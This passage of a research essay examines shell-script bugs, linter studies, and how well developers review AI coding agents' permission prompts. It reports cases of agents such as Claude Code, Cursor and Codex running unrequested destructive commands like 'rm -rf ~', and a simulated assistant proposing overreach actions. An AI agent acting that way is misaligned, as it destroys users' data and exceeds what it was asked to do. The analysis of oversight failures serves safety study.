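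The critics also had an easier task than a reviewer would have. They knew that the script had deleted someone's files, and the post they were answering showed the two crucial lines almost next to each other, with `[...]` in place of the rest. In the copy that Lazarek and colleagues analyzed, 342 lines separate the two, with 83 explicit branching points between them. Even ShellCheck had no rule for this pattern at the time.

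Some people misread the code even with these advantages. The news reports *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*, by Fulton, and *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files*, from CIO, both got the deletion slightly wrong. Virtual Curiosities got the first line wrong, and participants in the Hacker News discussion made other mistakes.

| Who | What they wrote | What Bash or `rm` does |
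|---|---|---|
| A poster in stkhlm's thread | `--preserve-root` is a protection if you "screw up" | It doesn't apply to `/*`, as another poster replied |
| A second poster | `STEAMROOT` will contain something when `rm` runs | It is empty if `cd` fails |
| A third poster | Without the slash, an empty variable would leave `rm` with no target | The asterisk would match everything in the current folder |
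| Fulton | The line is `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"`, without the asterisk | With an empty variable, GNU `rm` would normally refuse to run that version |
| CIO | The line removes the `STEAMROOT` folder | It removes the folder's contents, apart from hidden files |
| Virtual Curiosities | `${0%/*}` is empty if `$0` has no slash | It keeps the whole of `$0`, and `cd` then fails |

The third poster's suggestion would have replaced one dangerous command with another. In Fulton's version, leaving out a single asterisk turns the deletion into one the safeguard would have stopped.

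We can't calculate an error rate from these examples, because nobody counted the people who read the lines correctly and had no reason to post, and some of the writers were journalists working quickly. But the errors are hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone could have seen the fault, since these people were looking at it and already knew what it had done.

The evidence from before the accident is weaker. In *Don't try to move Steam on \*NIX*, a forum thread about the bug, a poster observed that a public copy of the script dated from 2013, so the line had been available to read for over a year before keyvin's report. Many people may have read it and noticed nothing, or hardly anyone may have opened the file. Users had little reason to inspect a script that Steam installed and ran for them.

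Bumblebee is a better case for the critics, because the whole error was on one line and spotting it took no special knowledge. Yet its author published it. Someone who has just typed a path, or who expects to see `/usr/lib`, may well read the intended path and miss the extra space.

The critics were right that the `rm` line in Steam's script was dangerous, but they were too confident about the fault. A reviewer who saw that line had good reason to check where `STEAMROOT` was set. It was set hundreds of lines away, in an expression that at least one person still explained wrongly ten years later.

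## Which shell mistakes do experienced programmers leave in published scripts?

The Steam and Bumblebee scripts became famous because they did damage. Most faulty scripts never do any, so researchers have to search published code to learn which mistakes ordinary scripts contain. Dong and colleagues ran ShellCheck on more than a million Bash scripts, and Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, a tool that finds faults ShellCheck misses.

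Neither study recorded how experienced the scripts' authors were. Most of the code came from GitHub, which hosts work by both beginners and professionals. Scripts in popular projects are the closest thing to a sample of experienced programmers' work.

### A million scripts and one linter

Dong and colleagues downloaded 1,352,768 different scripts from 516,659 public GitHub repositories. For comparison, they took 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 shell repositories with the most stars. They ran ShellCheck on the latest version of each script and kept the reports it graded as error, warning or info, ignoring those graded as style.

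ShellCheck reported at least one problem in 80.9% of the general scripts and 53.5% of the starred ones. The table combines the five most common reports from each group, with added examples. Each percentage in the table is the share of scripts with at least one such report.

| Report | Example | What can go wrong | General | Starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC2164 | `cd build` | If `cd` fails, the script carries on in the wrong folder | 21.5% | 8.1% |
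| SC2046 | `rm $(cat list.txt)` | Bash splits the inner command's output at spaces | 20.9% | 9.5% |
| SC2162 | `read line` | `read` drops backslashes, so `C:\temp` becomes `C:temp` | 12% | not in top five |
| SC2155 | `local dir="$(mktemp -d)"` | `local` succeeds even if `mktemp` fails, which hides the failure | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| SC2068 | `cp $@ backup/` | Bash splits any argument that contains a space | 6% | 2.6% |
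| SC2128 | `rm $files`, where `files` is a list | Bash uses only the first item | not in top five | 3.2% |

Some of these mistakes are nearly universal among scripts that use the command. Only 13.7% of the general scripts use `read`, but nearly nine in ten of those omit the `-r` option, which keeps backslashes intact. Because the omission is so common, the programmers who make it probably either don't know about the option or have never needed it. About 38% of the scripts use `cd`, and roughly half of those change folder at least once without checking that it worked.

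Dong and colleagues expected the starred scripts to contain fewer mistakes, because several people are likely to maintain them and may have reviewed them or run a linter. But the starred scripts also seem to do less, and a script with fewer commands has fewer chances to contain a mistake. `rm` appears in 17.7% of the starred scripts, against 33.1% of the general scripts, and even `echo` is less common.

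Length alone could produce a gap of this size. If each line independently had a 1% chance of triggering a report, about 80% of 160-line scripts would have at least one report, compared with about 53% of 76-line scripts. These lengths are invented, but the example shows that most scripts can have a problem even if 99% of lines have none.

The way the researchers collected the general scripts may also have raised the figure. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they ran 25,000 searches, each for files within a narrow range of sizes. If searches for common small sizes reached that limit, the sample contains too high a proportion of large scripts, which tended to have more reports (a linear correlation of 0.38).

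### The warning missing from the table

ShellCheck reports an unquoted variable, as in `rm $file`, under the code SC2086. Dong and colleagues use SC2086 as their sample report and show it at the "info" level, which they say they included in their counts. Yet it appears in neither of their top-five lists, and they don't explain why.

*An Empirical Study on Bash Language Usage in Github* (Li, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the exact ShellCheck command and version. The command doesn't exclude any reports, and the thesis prints the same lists without explanation.

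The five listed problems seem to leave out a common one. Even if no script had more than one of the five, they could account for only 69.1% of the general scripts and 28.7% of the starred ones, so at least 12% of the general scripts and 25% of the starred ones must have had only other reports. Unquoted variables could easily account for many of these scripts, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. They also aren't enough to establish that an unchecked `cd` is the most common problem, although it tops the general list.

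### Bugs that developers fixed

A linter report may never cause trouble, so Dong and colleagues also examined bugs that developers had corrected. They picked 200 commits, or saved changes, whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "bug". Half came from five large, active projects and half from the general collection. Three of the researchers, all proficient in Bash, inspected the commits separately and discussed their answers each week. Some commits fixed several things, which gave them 214 changes to classify:

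- **Bash semantics, 57 changes.** The author had misused a Bash feature or a standard command, for example by writing `rm /some_folder` without the `-r` needed to delete a folder.
- **Application logic, 122 changes.** The commands worked as Bash defines them, but the script did the wrong thing for its purpose.
- **Bash syntax, 3 changes.** One example is a missing space before a closing `]]`.
- **False positives, 32 changes.** These didn't fix a bug, or the bug wasn't in a Bash script.

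The researchers then grouped the 57 Bash-specific bugs by cause. The paper names five groups, which cover 35 of them.

| Cause | Bugs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 9 | Missing quotes, or single quotes confused with double quotes |
| Files and folders | 8 | Assuming that a file or folder exists |
| Command options | 6 | Using an invalid option, or the wrong one |
| Permissions | 6 | Running a command without the administrator rights it needs |
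| Error handling | 6 | Assuming that every command in a chain succeeds |

Quoting mistakes are the largest group, but they account for only 9 of the 182 real fixes (5%). Missing quotes may rarely do harm, or people may not notice when they do. Programmers may also correct many of them before publishing, as they presumably do with syntax errors, which stop a script immediately.

ShellCheck could catch most of the missing quotes but was less effective at catching the wrong kind of quotes. It can't determine whether a file will exist or whether the user will have the right permissions.

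Some developers fixed error handling by joining commands with `&&` so that a failure would stop the later ones, while others added `|| true` so that a failure would not stop the script. A reviewer can't tell which fix is correct without knowing which failures the author wanted to tolerate.

### Simulating a script before it runs

ShellCheck mainly looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text. SaSh instead simulates the script without running it, using symbolic execution. It uses a symbol to stand for all the values a variable could have. When the script reaches an `if` or an `&&`, SaSh follows both outcomes and records what must be true in each. A program called a solver then checks whether a dangerous outcome is possible.

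For the Steam script, SaSh follows one path where `cd` succeeds and one where it fails. On the failing path, it records that `STEAMROOT` is empty. When it reaches the `rm` line hundreds of lines later, it determines that the target is `/*` and reports the deletion.

Shell commands would make a complete simulation impossibly large, so SaSh simplifies in several ways:

- **Values.** For text it can't know in advance, SaSh keeps only a fixed beginning, a fixed ending and the number of arguments the text could become. This is enough to notice that `rm $1/usr` might receive `/usr` as a separate argument.
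- **Commands.** The researchers wrote short descriptions of what common commands do. The one for `rm` states that, if it succeeds, the paths it received no longer exist.
- **Files.** SaSh keeps a list of paths, each marked as a file, a folder or deleted. It also tracks whether the script has read a file, so it can warn when a script overwrites data that nothing has used.
- **Failures.** Almost any command can fail, and a tool that considered every failure would warn about nearly every line. SaSh assumes that commands succeed unless the script itself branches on the result.
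- **Order of search.** SaSh first explores branches that contain destructive commands such as `rm`.

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh and ShellCheck on 61 programs with 116 documented bugs, and on the repaired versions. They credited ShellCheck with finding a bug if it gave any related warning, even an imprecise one.

| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
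| Bugs found in reworded scripts, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Bugs still reported after the repair | 0 | 7 |

For the second row, the researchers took the 42 bugs that ShellCheck had found and rewrote the code so that it behaved the same but looked different. The zero shows that ShellCheck depends on how a line looks, but it doesn't show how often programmers write lines that it misses.

The first row probably overstates how well SaSh performs, because the researchers chose the eight types of bug it looks for after reviewing these same programs. It may do less well on programs they hadn't reviewed.

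ShellCheck's success rate may also be overstated, since 18 of the 42 bugs it found came from a single backup script for MongoDB, a database system. The script marked comments with `//`, as in C, instead of the shell's `#`. In a line such as `DB=shop // the database to copy`, Bash treats `//` as a command and sets `DB` only while it tries to run that command, so the variable has no value afterward. This one misunderstanding counted as 18 bugs. Without this script, ShellCheck found 24 of 98 bugs.

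The collection also mixes long installers by professionals with short commands from people asking for help on web forums. Seven of the programs are one line long, and six come from reports about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The collection is useful for comparing tools, but it can't show which mistakes experienced programmers make most often.

### Bugs that depend on distance or intent

Debian, a version of Linux, has a script called `debootstrap` that installs a basic Debian system in a folder. In 2005 a user reported that running it with `--print-debs`, which lists packages, had deleted their home folder. If the user didn't name a target folder, the script used the current one and later deleted it.

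The line that set the folder path and the `rm -rf` that deleted the folder were 276 lines apart, with a 20-branch loop for handling the script's options between them. SaSh found the bug within 30 seconds when it targeted the destructive command first, but couldn't find it in an hour without that strategy. A person reviewing the script would probably also do better to start at the `rm` and work backward.

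SaSh missed one bug, in another version of `debootstrap`. When run with the same option, the script deleted a folder the user had named. Many scripts are right to do this, so SaSh doesn't flag it by default. To spot the bug, a reader would have to know that a command for printing a list shouldn't delete anything.

A further example moved files with `find`, `xargs` and `mv`. In simplified form, it was:

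```
find . -name '*.dat' | xargs -I{} mv {} results
```

If `results` is a folder, `mv` puts each file into it. If `results` doesn't exist, `mv` gives the first file that name, then overwrites it with each later file, so only the last one remains. SaSh reported that the command would lose data unless the folder already existed, which is as much as anyone could conclude from the text.

### Why ShellCheck warns about the repaired Steam script

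Lazarek and colleagues also tested both tools on a repaired version of the Steam script, in which an `if` lets the `rm` line run only when `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. ShellCheck 0.11.0 gives the same warning before and after the repair, because it looks for an `rm` command with a variable followed by a slash, and the repair didn't change that line.

A tool has to connect the repaired line with the test above it to see that the line is safe from an empty value. ShellCheck's manual describes some analysis of how values move through a script, but this analysis evidently doesn't remove the warning. SaSh follows the path on which `STEAMROOT` is empty, finds that the `if` blocks the deletion, and gives no warning.

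ShellCheck can also miss the same fault in a different form. If the programmer moves the slash into the variable, the dangerous lines become:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)/"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*
```

When `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` now contains just `/`, and Bash again expands the pattern to `/*`. ShellCheck gives no relevant warning, because the slash is no longer next to the variable in the `rm` command.

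According to Lazarek and colleagues, ShellCheck added checks for the Steam and Bumblebee patterns only after those accidents. Counts of its warnings therefore partly reflect which mistakes are already notorious, and they leave out any mistake for which nobody has written a rule.

### New bugs in well-known projects

Lazarek and colleagues also ran SaSh on current open-source code and reported 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 projects. They inspected each bug by hand and sent the maintainers a proposed fix. Maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes by the time the paper appeared.

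This is better evidence about experienced programmers because the projects include PyTorch and vLLM, which many AI developers use, and Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. The table groups the bugs by the paper's short descriptions of them.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong quotes, or trouble with spaces | 27 | Unquoted paths in the P4 compiler's build scripts could make a cleanup delete the wrong files |
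| Unset, undefined or mistyped variables | 13 | A script in PyTorch stops before it can use a fallback value |
| Checks for failure that never take effect | 10 | vLLM's test scripts contain failure handling that can't run |
| Other | 20 | A script in Batocera Linux overwrites a log that it should add to |

In 22 of the 27 bugs in the first row, a delete or cleanup command could remove the wrong target. But 12 of them were in one project, the P4 compiler, which translates programs for network equipment. Those 12 could all come from one person's habit, and they would be harmless on machines whose folder names contain no spaces.

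The failure checks are more revealing. The following script shows one way they can go wrong:

```
set -e
make
if [ $? -ne 0 ]; then
  echo "Build failed"
fi
```

`make` builds the program, and `$?` holds its exit status. The message can never appear, although a reader would probably expect it when the build fails. `set -e` makes Bash exit when a command fails, with some exceptions, so a failed `make` ends the script before the `if`. If the build succeeds, Bash reaches the `if`, but the test is false.

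`set -u` can disable a fallback in a similar way. It makes Bash exit with an error when a script uses an unset variable, so if `MIRROR` is unset, a line such as `[ -z "$MIRROR" ] && MIRROR=default` ends the script before setting the default.

A programmer might knowingly leave out quotes because they control the folder names, but nobody deliberately writes a check that can't work. Such a check is therefore a stronger sign of a misunderstanding than missing quotes are. However, the check may have worked when its author wrote it, and someone else may have added `set -e` later without looking at the rest of the script.

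### Build scripts and Debian packages

Build scripts turn source code into finished programs. In *Your Build Scripts Stink*, Tamanna, Chandrani and colleagues (2025) examined 5,882 Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make scripts from 4,877 GitHub repositories. Their linter, Sniffer, found 10,895 signs of poor practice in 13 categories.

Most of these problems have little to do with the shell. The most common one in Maven files was an unencrypted web address. The largest category in Makefiles was "Wildcard Usage", which the paper defines as writing `*` or `+` instead of a version number, so that the tool may download whichever version of a library is available. It doesn't refer to file name patterns such as `*.txt`. Makefiles don't normally list library versions this way, so it's unclear what all 2,205 cases were.

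Makefiles consist largely of shell commands, so missing error handling in them is the closest match to the shell problems above. Sniffer found 988 cases in 3,887 Makefiles. Tamanna and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, found that published scripts often don't handle failure.

To test Sniffer, the researchers asked 20 computer science graduate students to look for the 13 problems in 72 scripts. At least two students checked each script, using written definitions. They sometimes disagreed about whether a problem was there, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This score isn't an error rate, because two people can agree and both be wrong. The students also needed only some familiarity with build scripts to take part.

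Debian's package scripts have more experienced authors. The scripts run with full administrator rights when someone installs, updates or removes a program, and package maintainers have to follow a written policy. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) counted more than 28,000 of these scripts, almost all written for the POSIX shell. Their tools look for certain violations of the policy and, like SaSh, use symbolic execution.

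A later paper on the project, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, reports more than 150 violations that led to bug reports. That is about one for every 180 scripts, far below the 80.9% of scripts in which ShellCheck found something. The tools looked for different things, so the difference doesn't prove that Debian's maintainers are more careful. ShellCheck reports many lines that might fail one day, whereas the Debian researchers checked for specific policy violations and may have missed other bugs.

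The Debian findings are less likely to be false alarms, though. Maintainers had fixed more than two-thirds of the reported violations, which suggests they generally agreed these were mistakes.

### From mistakes in scripts to mistakes in reading

These numbers don't measure how often experienced programmers misread shell code, because an author may understand a line that ShellCheck warns about. One stated goal of ShellCheck is to find pitfalls that may cause "an advanced user's otherwise working script to fail under future circumstances". An author may know about such a pitfall and decide that those circumstances won't arise.

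Sometimes the flagged code is exactly right. Code Climate, a code-checking service, reproduces ShellCheck's own example of a variable that should stay unquoted:

```
[[ $1 == "--trace-commands" ]] && debug="-x"
bash $debug script
```

If the user asks for tracing, the second line becomes `bash -x script`, which prints each command as it runs. Otherwise `debug` is normally empty, so the unquoted variable expands to nothing and Bash runs `bash script`. If the variable were quoted, the inner Bash would receive an empty argument and try to run a script with no name. `${debug:+"-x"}` is a tidier way to write this, but whoever wrote the original line may have understood it perfectly. ShellCheck's manual also explains how to turn off individual warnings with a comment in the script, although a programmer who does so could still be wrong.

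Writing a faulty line is also different from misreading one. An author can forget quotes while distracted, then spot the mistake immediately when asked what the line does. A reviewer reading the line for the first time may notice a stray space that the author overlooked, but may not know what the variables contain or where the script will run, which the author usually does. We can't tell from bug counts which of them would predict the line's effect more accurately.

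Like the counts of regular expression bugs, these figures leave out the lines that people read correctly, so they can't give a misreading rate. If a reviewer spots a missing quote and the author fixes it before the change goes in, the finished script contains no trace of the mistake. A bug can also survive for years without anyone misreading it if nobody opens the script.

The studies show that a reading test should include an unchecked `cd`, an unquoted command substitution, the wrong kind of quotes and a failure check that `set -e` disables. It should also include correct lines that look suspicious, such as the `rm` in the repaired Steam script. Otherwise, a reader who distrusts every variable would score well without understanding the code.

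Ordinary review may not reliably remove shell mistakes, since the bugs in PyTorch, vLLM and Next.js survived whatever checks those projects use and were published. We don't know whether reviewers misread the lines, skimmed them or considered the risk acceptable. A clean ShellCheck result is limited reassurance too, since ShellCheck gave no related warning for 74 of the 116 known bugs.

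## How closely do developers read the commands that AI agents ask to run?

Reviewers can study a published script for as long as they like, yet they still missed the bugs in PyTorch and vLLM. A developer supervising an agent sees commands one at a time, usually while working on something else. Anthropic's documentation nevertheless makes Claude Code users responsible for checking that a proposed command is safe before approving it.

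### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. About 70% of those surveyed had worked in IT for at least six years. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure if they had, answered questions about how they handle the requests.

| Statement | Share of 107 respondents |
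|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| I focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The first five shares add up to more than 100%, so some people chose several answers. The same person may, for example, skim a request to list files but read a request to delete them. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain administrator rights, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Wildcards and regular expressions also made interviewees cautious.

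These figures are self-reported, and the survey didn't test whether respondents could tell what a command would do. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more respondents have grown less careful than admitted it. The questions covered file edits and data access as well as shell commands, and the respondents were volunteers, who may have stronger views on permissions than most developers.

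The interviews suggest why attention drops. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." They had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third finds manual approval exhausting but still asks the agent to explain deletions and would rather delete things personally.

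### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions in passing that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, but gives no sample size or period. People who argue that nobody reads these prompts often cite this figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and doesn't explain the difference.

Most commands that an agent proposes deserve approval, so an approval rate doesn't measure how often developers make errors. If 20 of 10,000 commands were harmful, a perfect reader would approve the other 9,980, or 99.8%. The next table uses the same invented numbers to compare three readers who each approve 97% of the commands.

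| Reader | Harmful commands refused, out of 20 | Harmless commands refused, out of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything harmful and some harmless commands | 20 | 280 |
| Refuses at random | about 1 | about 299 |
| Refuses only harmless commands that look unfamiliar | 0 | 300 |

The approval rate can't tell these readers apart. To calculate an error rate, someone has to know which commands were harmful.

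Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This contrast offers some support for that interpretation, but users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to refuse a command that lists files.

The rate also leaves out the many commands that run without a prompt asking the developer to review them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance.

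### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew which command was harmful. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and thought they were taking part in a coding study, but didn't know which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

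Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is much closer to an error rate than the 93% figure, but it still doesn't measure reading accuracy. A tester who approved the command may have ignored it, misread it, or understood it and decided that a test environment didn't matter. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers, but its article doesn't report how well they knew the shell or list the commands. The company was also arguing for auto mode, and a poor human score supports that argument.

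Even if half of the people who approved the command would have refused it on their own machines, 43% of all testers would still have approved it.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. If the software showed the command at a random point in the session, repetition is the most likely cause of the drop, but the article doesn't say how that point was chosen. The drop is consistent with what a third of Salerno's respondents said, that they had become less careful.

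Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety monitoring flagged, an AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### How approving differs from writing

A programmer writing a command starts with a goal and picks a program they know or looks up one they don't. When an agent writes the command, the person approving it has to work out why each part is there. The command may include programs or options that person doesn't know, and they can approve it without looking those up.

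Reading has the advantage that an approver doesn't have to recall commands or put them in order, but an approver can recognize every part of a command and still lack the information that determines its effect.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and recompiles a program. What `make clean` removes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes only the `build/` folder, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history, but the approver would see the same command in both. A programmer who had written the Makefile would know what the command deletes, although one who typed it in an unfamiliar project could make the same mistake as the approver.

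The approver also has to decide whether the command fits the task, and can get this wrong even after predicting the command's effect exactly. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are lines of development in a code repository). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

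In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. People ought to be better at this judgment because they know what they meant, but they also approve actions they never asked for, even when there is no shell syntax to decipher.

### Actions that nobody had asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

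One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, much as a developer does in Claude Code's Manual mode. They approved 96 of the 238 overreach actions they saw (40.3%).

| Overreach action | Approved by, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
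| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 |

Some approvals were not mistakes, since many people would welcome a call to the airport even if they hadn't asked for one. Excluding the call, the approval rate falls to 32%. About a third of the group approved permanently deleting a file, which is harder to defend as a helpful extra.

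Participants approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't clicking blindly. They approved about 73% of necessary and overreaching actions combined, but that figure doesn't measure how often they approved the overreaching ones.

In a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participants, who approved 46.1% of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why this rate was higher, and the comparison is uneven because the rules had already allowed or blocked some of the actions. All three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach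 a person has stopped.

The experiment doesn't give a rate for developers. The simulated actions had no real consequences, and a developer may know the task and the files far better. But a plain sentence about deleting a timesheet is easier to understand than most of the shell lines in the earlier sections. Participants who judged all 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. That would be enough time to read a short command, but rarely enough to also look up a variable and list a folder.

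### Agents that deleted the wrong files

Several users have reported that a coding agent deleted far more than it should have. The table includes only cases where a report gives the command.

| Reported | Agent | Command | What it deleted | Did a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Cursor | `rm -rf ~ && ls -la` | Part of the user's home folder | The user says there was no request |
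| November 2025 | Claude Code | `rm -rf ~` | The user's home folder | Not recorded |
| December 2025 | Claude Code | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | The user's home folder | Not recorded |
| July 2026 | Codex | `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox` | Most of the files in the user's home folder | Not recorded, but the agent was in a high-autonomy mode |
| Undated | Codex on Windows | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""` | Almost everything in the project folder | Not recorded |

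The August case comes from fegome90-cmd, in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*. The user had asked for help with a web project, and the agent tried to delete the whole home folder "without warning or confirmation". macOS blocked some of the deletions. In its reply, Cursor recommended using auto-run only in an isolated environment. Auto-run lets the agent run commands without asking. The reply suggests that it was on, though the user didn't mention it.

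The November case was a quoting error. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, Claude Code had earlier created a folder named `~` by mistake. When it tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the unquoted tilde with the path of the user's home folder. Either `rm -rf '~'` or `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the stray folder instead. A reader who knew about the stray folder might have been more likely to approve the command, because it appeared to name that folder. Docker sells isolated environments for agents, so it has a reason to emphasize such accidents. It also calls the error a "shell-glob expansion bug", although tilde expansion is a separate step from globbing.

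The command from December is easier to judge. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, quotes the explanation Claude gave after examining the log. The first three arguments are project folders, and the fourth, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder. Anyone who read to the end of the line and knew what a tilde means could have caught the mistake. Docker reports that the user had only asked for a cleanup of packages in an old repository.

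AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers a July 2026 case in which, according to the investor Matt Shumer, a secondary agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expanded `$HOME` wrongly during a cleanup. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, on several such reports. Sottiaux explained that the model tried to make `HOME` point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox or automatic review. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects that explanation to Shumer's case. The recorded command contains the full path, so a reader who recognized the folder would not have needed to understand variable expansion. If the agent had written `$HOME` instead, the reader would also have had to know whether an earlier step had changed its value.

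A Windows command meant to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` ran for about 14 seconds and emptied the project. The command passed through two shells, PowerShell and the older `cmd`, and *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* suggests that the folder name got lost between them. That is plausible, because PowerShell doesn't treat a backslash before a quotation mark the way Bash does, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. A reader could have seen the right folder name in the command and still approved a command that emptied the project.

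None of these reports describes a developer who studied the command, misunderstood it and approved it. The closest is an undated post on Cursor's forum, *System security failure*, whose author admits to a "fat fingered accept" of a command that deleted their home folder. They pressed the wrong thing rather than misreading the command. The post gives the command as `rm rf ~`, which wouldn't delete a folder without a hyphen before `rf`, so this is probably a typo in the post.

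These cases can't show how often approval fails. Developers who refuse a bad command have little reason to write about it, and several of these commands may never have appeared in an approval prompt. None of the commands contains a wildcard, but that may be chance in such a small collection.

### How often would a good reader miss one?

A developer who catches most harmful commands can still miss one fairly often if an agent proposes enough of them. As an example with assumed figures, suppose a developer reviews 200 commands every working day, 1 in 500 is harmful, and the developer catches 80% of those. The developer would then miss a harmful command once every 12.5 working days on average.

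- The developer meets 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 harmful commands a day, or one every two and a half days.
- They miss 20% of those, which is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 a day.
- They therefore miss one about every 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 working days.

The next table keeps the first two assumptions and changes the catch rate. The last column treats each command as independent of the others.

| Harmful commands caught | Average time between misses | Chance of at least one miss in 20 working days |
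|---|---|---|
| 99% | 250 days | 8% |
| 95% | 50 days | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5 days | 80% |
| 50% | 5 days | 98% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 2.9 days | over 99% |
| 0%, approving everything | 2.5 days | over 99% |

At the rate in Anthropic's test, reading the prompts would barely help. Improvements near the top of the table matter much more, because going from 80% to 95% cuts misses from 20% to 5%.

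The weakest assumption is that 1 command in 500 is harmful. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, a developer who caught 80% of harmful commands would miss one about every 1,250 working days, or roughly five years. The true rate surely depends on the agent, the task and what counts as harm, since losing a temporary file is less serious than losing a home folder.

Misses probably aren't independent either. A developer who has stopped reading by late afternoon will miss any dangerous command that comes up then, and almost everyone will miss certain kinds. Someone might catch every `rm -rf ~/` but miss every `make clean` with a destructive Makefile, and a single catch rate wouldn't show the difference.

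A higher catch rate also takes more time. At 8 seconds per prompt, the average in Yan's experiment, 200 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes. Spending 30 seconds on each one to check variables and folders would take 100 minutes, and 499 of every 500 checks would find nothing wrong.

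## Which ways of writing or showing a command make its effects easier to judge?

A developer can check commands faster if they are easier to understand. An agent can help by writing commands more plainly, and the program that asks for approval can help by showing which files a command would change.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an online shop's log files that are more than 30 days old, but to keep the audit logs. The agent proposes this line:

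```
cd $APP_DIR/logs; find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 | grep -v audit | xargs rm -rf
```

`find` lists the old log files, `grep -v audit` drops every line that contains "audit", and `xargs` passes what remains to `rm -rf` as arguments. `APP_DIR` holds `/srv/shop`, and `/srv/shop/logs` contains six items.

| Item | Last changed | What the user wants | What the line does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `api.log` | yesterday | keep | keeps it |
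| `api-may.log` | 60 days ago | delete | deletes it |
| `old orders.log` | 60 days ago | delete | keeps it |
| `old`, a folder of invoices | 60 days ago | keep | deletes it |
| `audit.log` | 60 days ago | keep | keeps it |
| `Audit-eu.log` | 60 days ago | keep | deletes it |

The command handles half of them incorrectly. `xargs` splits its input at spaces, so `./old orders.log` becomes `./old` and `orders.log`, and `rm -rf` deletes `./old`, the folder of invoices. `orders.log` doesn't exist, but `-f` suppresses the error. `grep` is case-sensitive, so `Audit-eu.log` gets past the filter.

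### Rewriting the line in stages

The first change removes the `cd` and protects the variable:

```
find "${APP_DIR:?}/logs" -name '*.log' -mtime +30 | grep -v audit | xargs rm -rf
```

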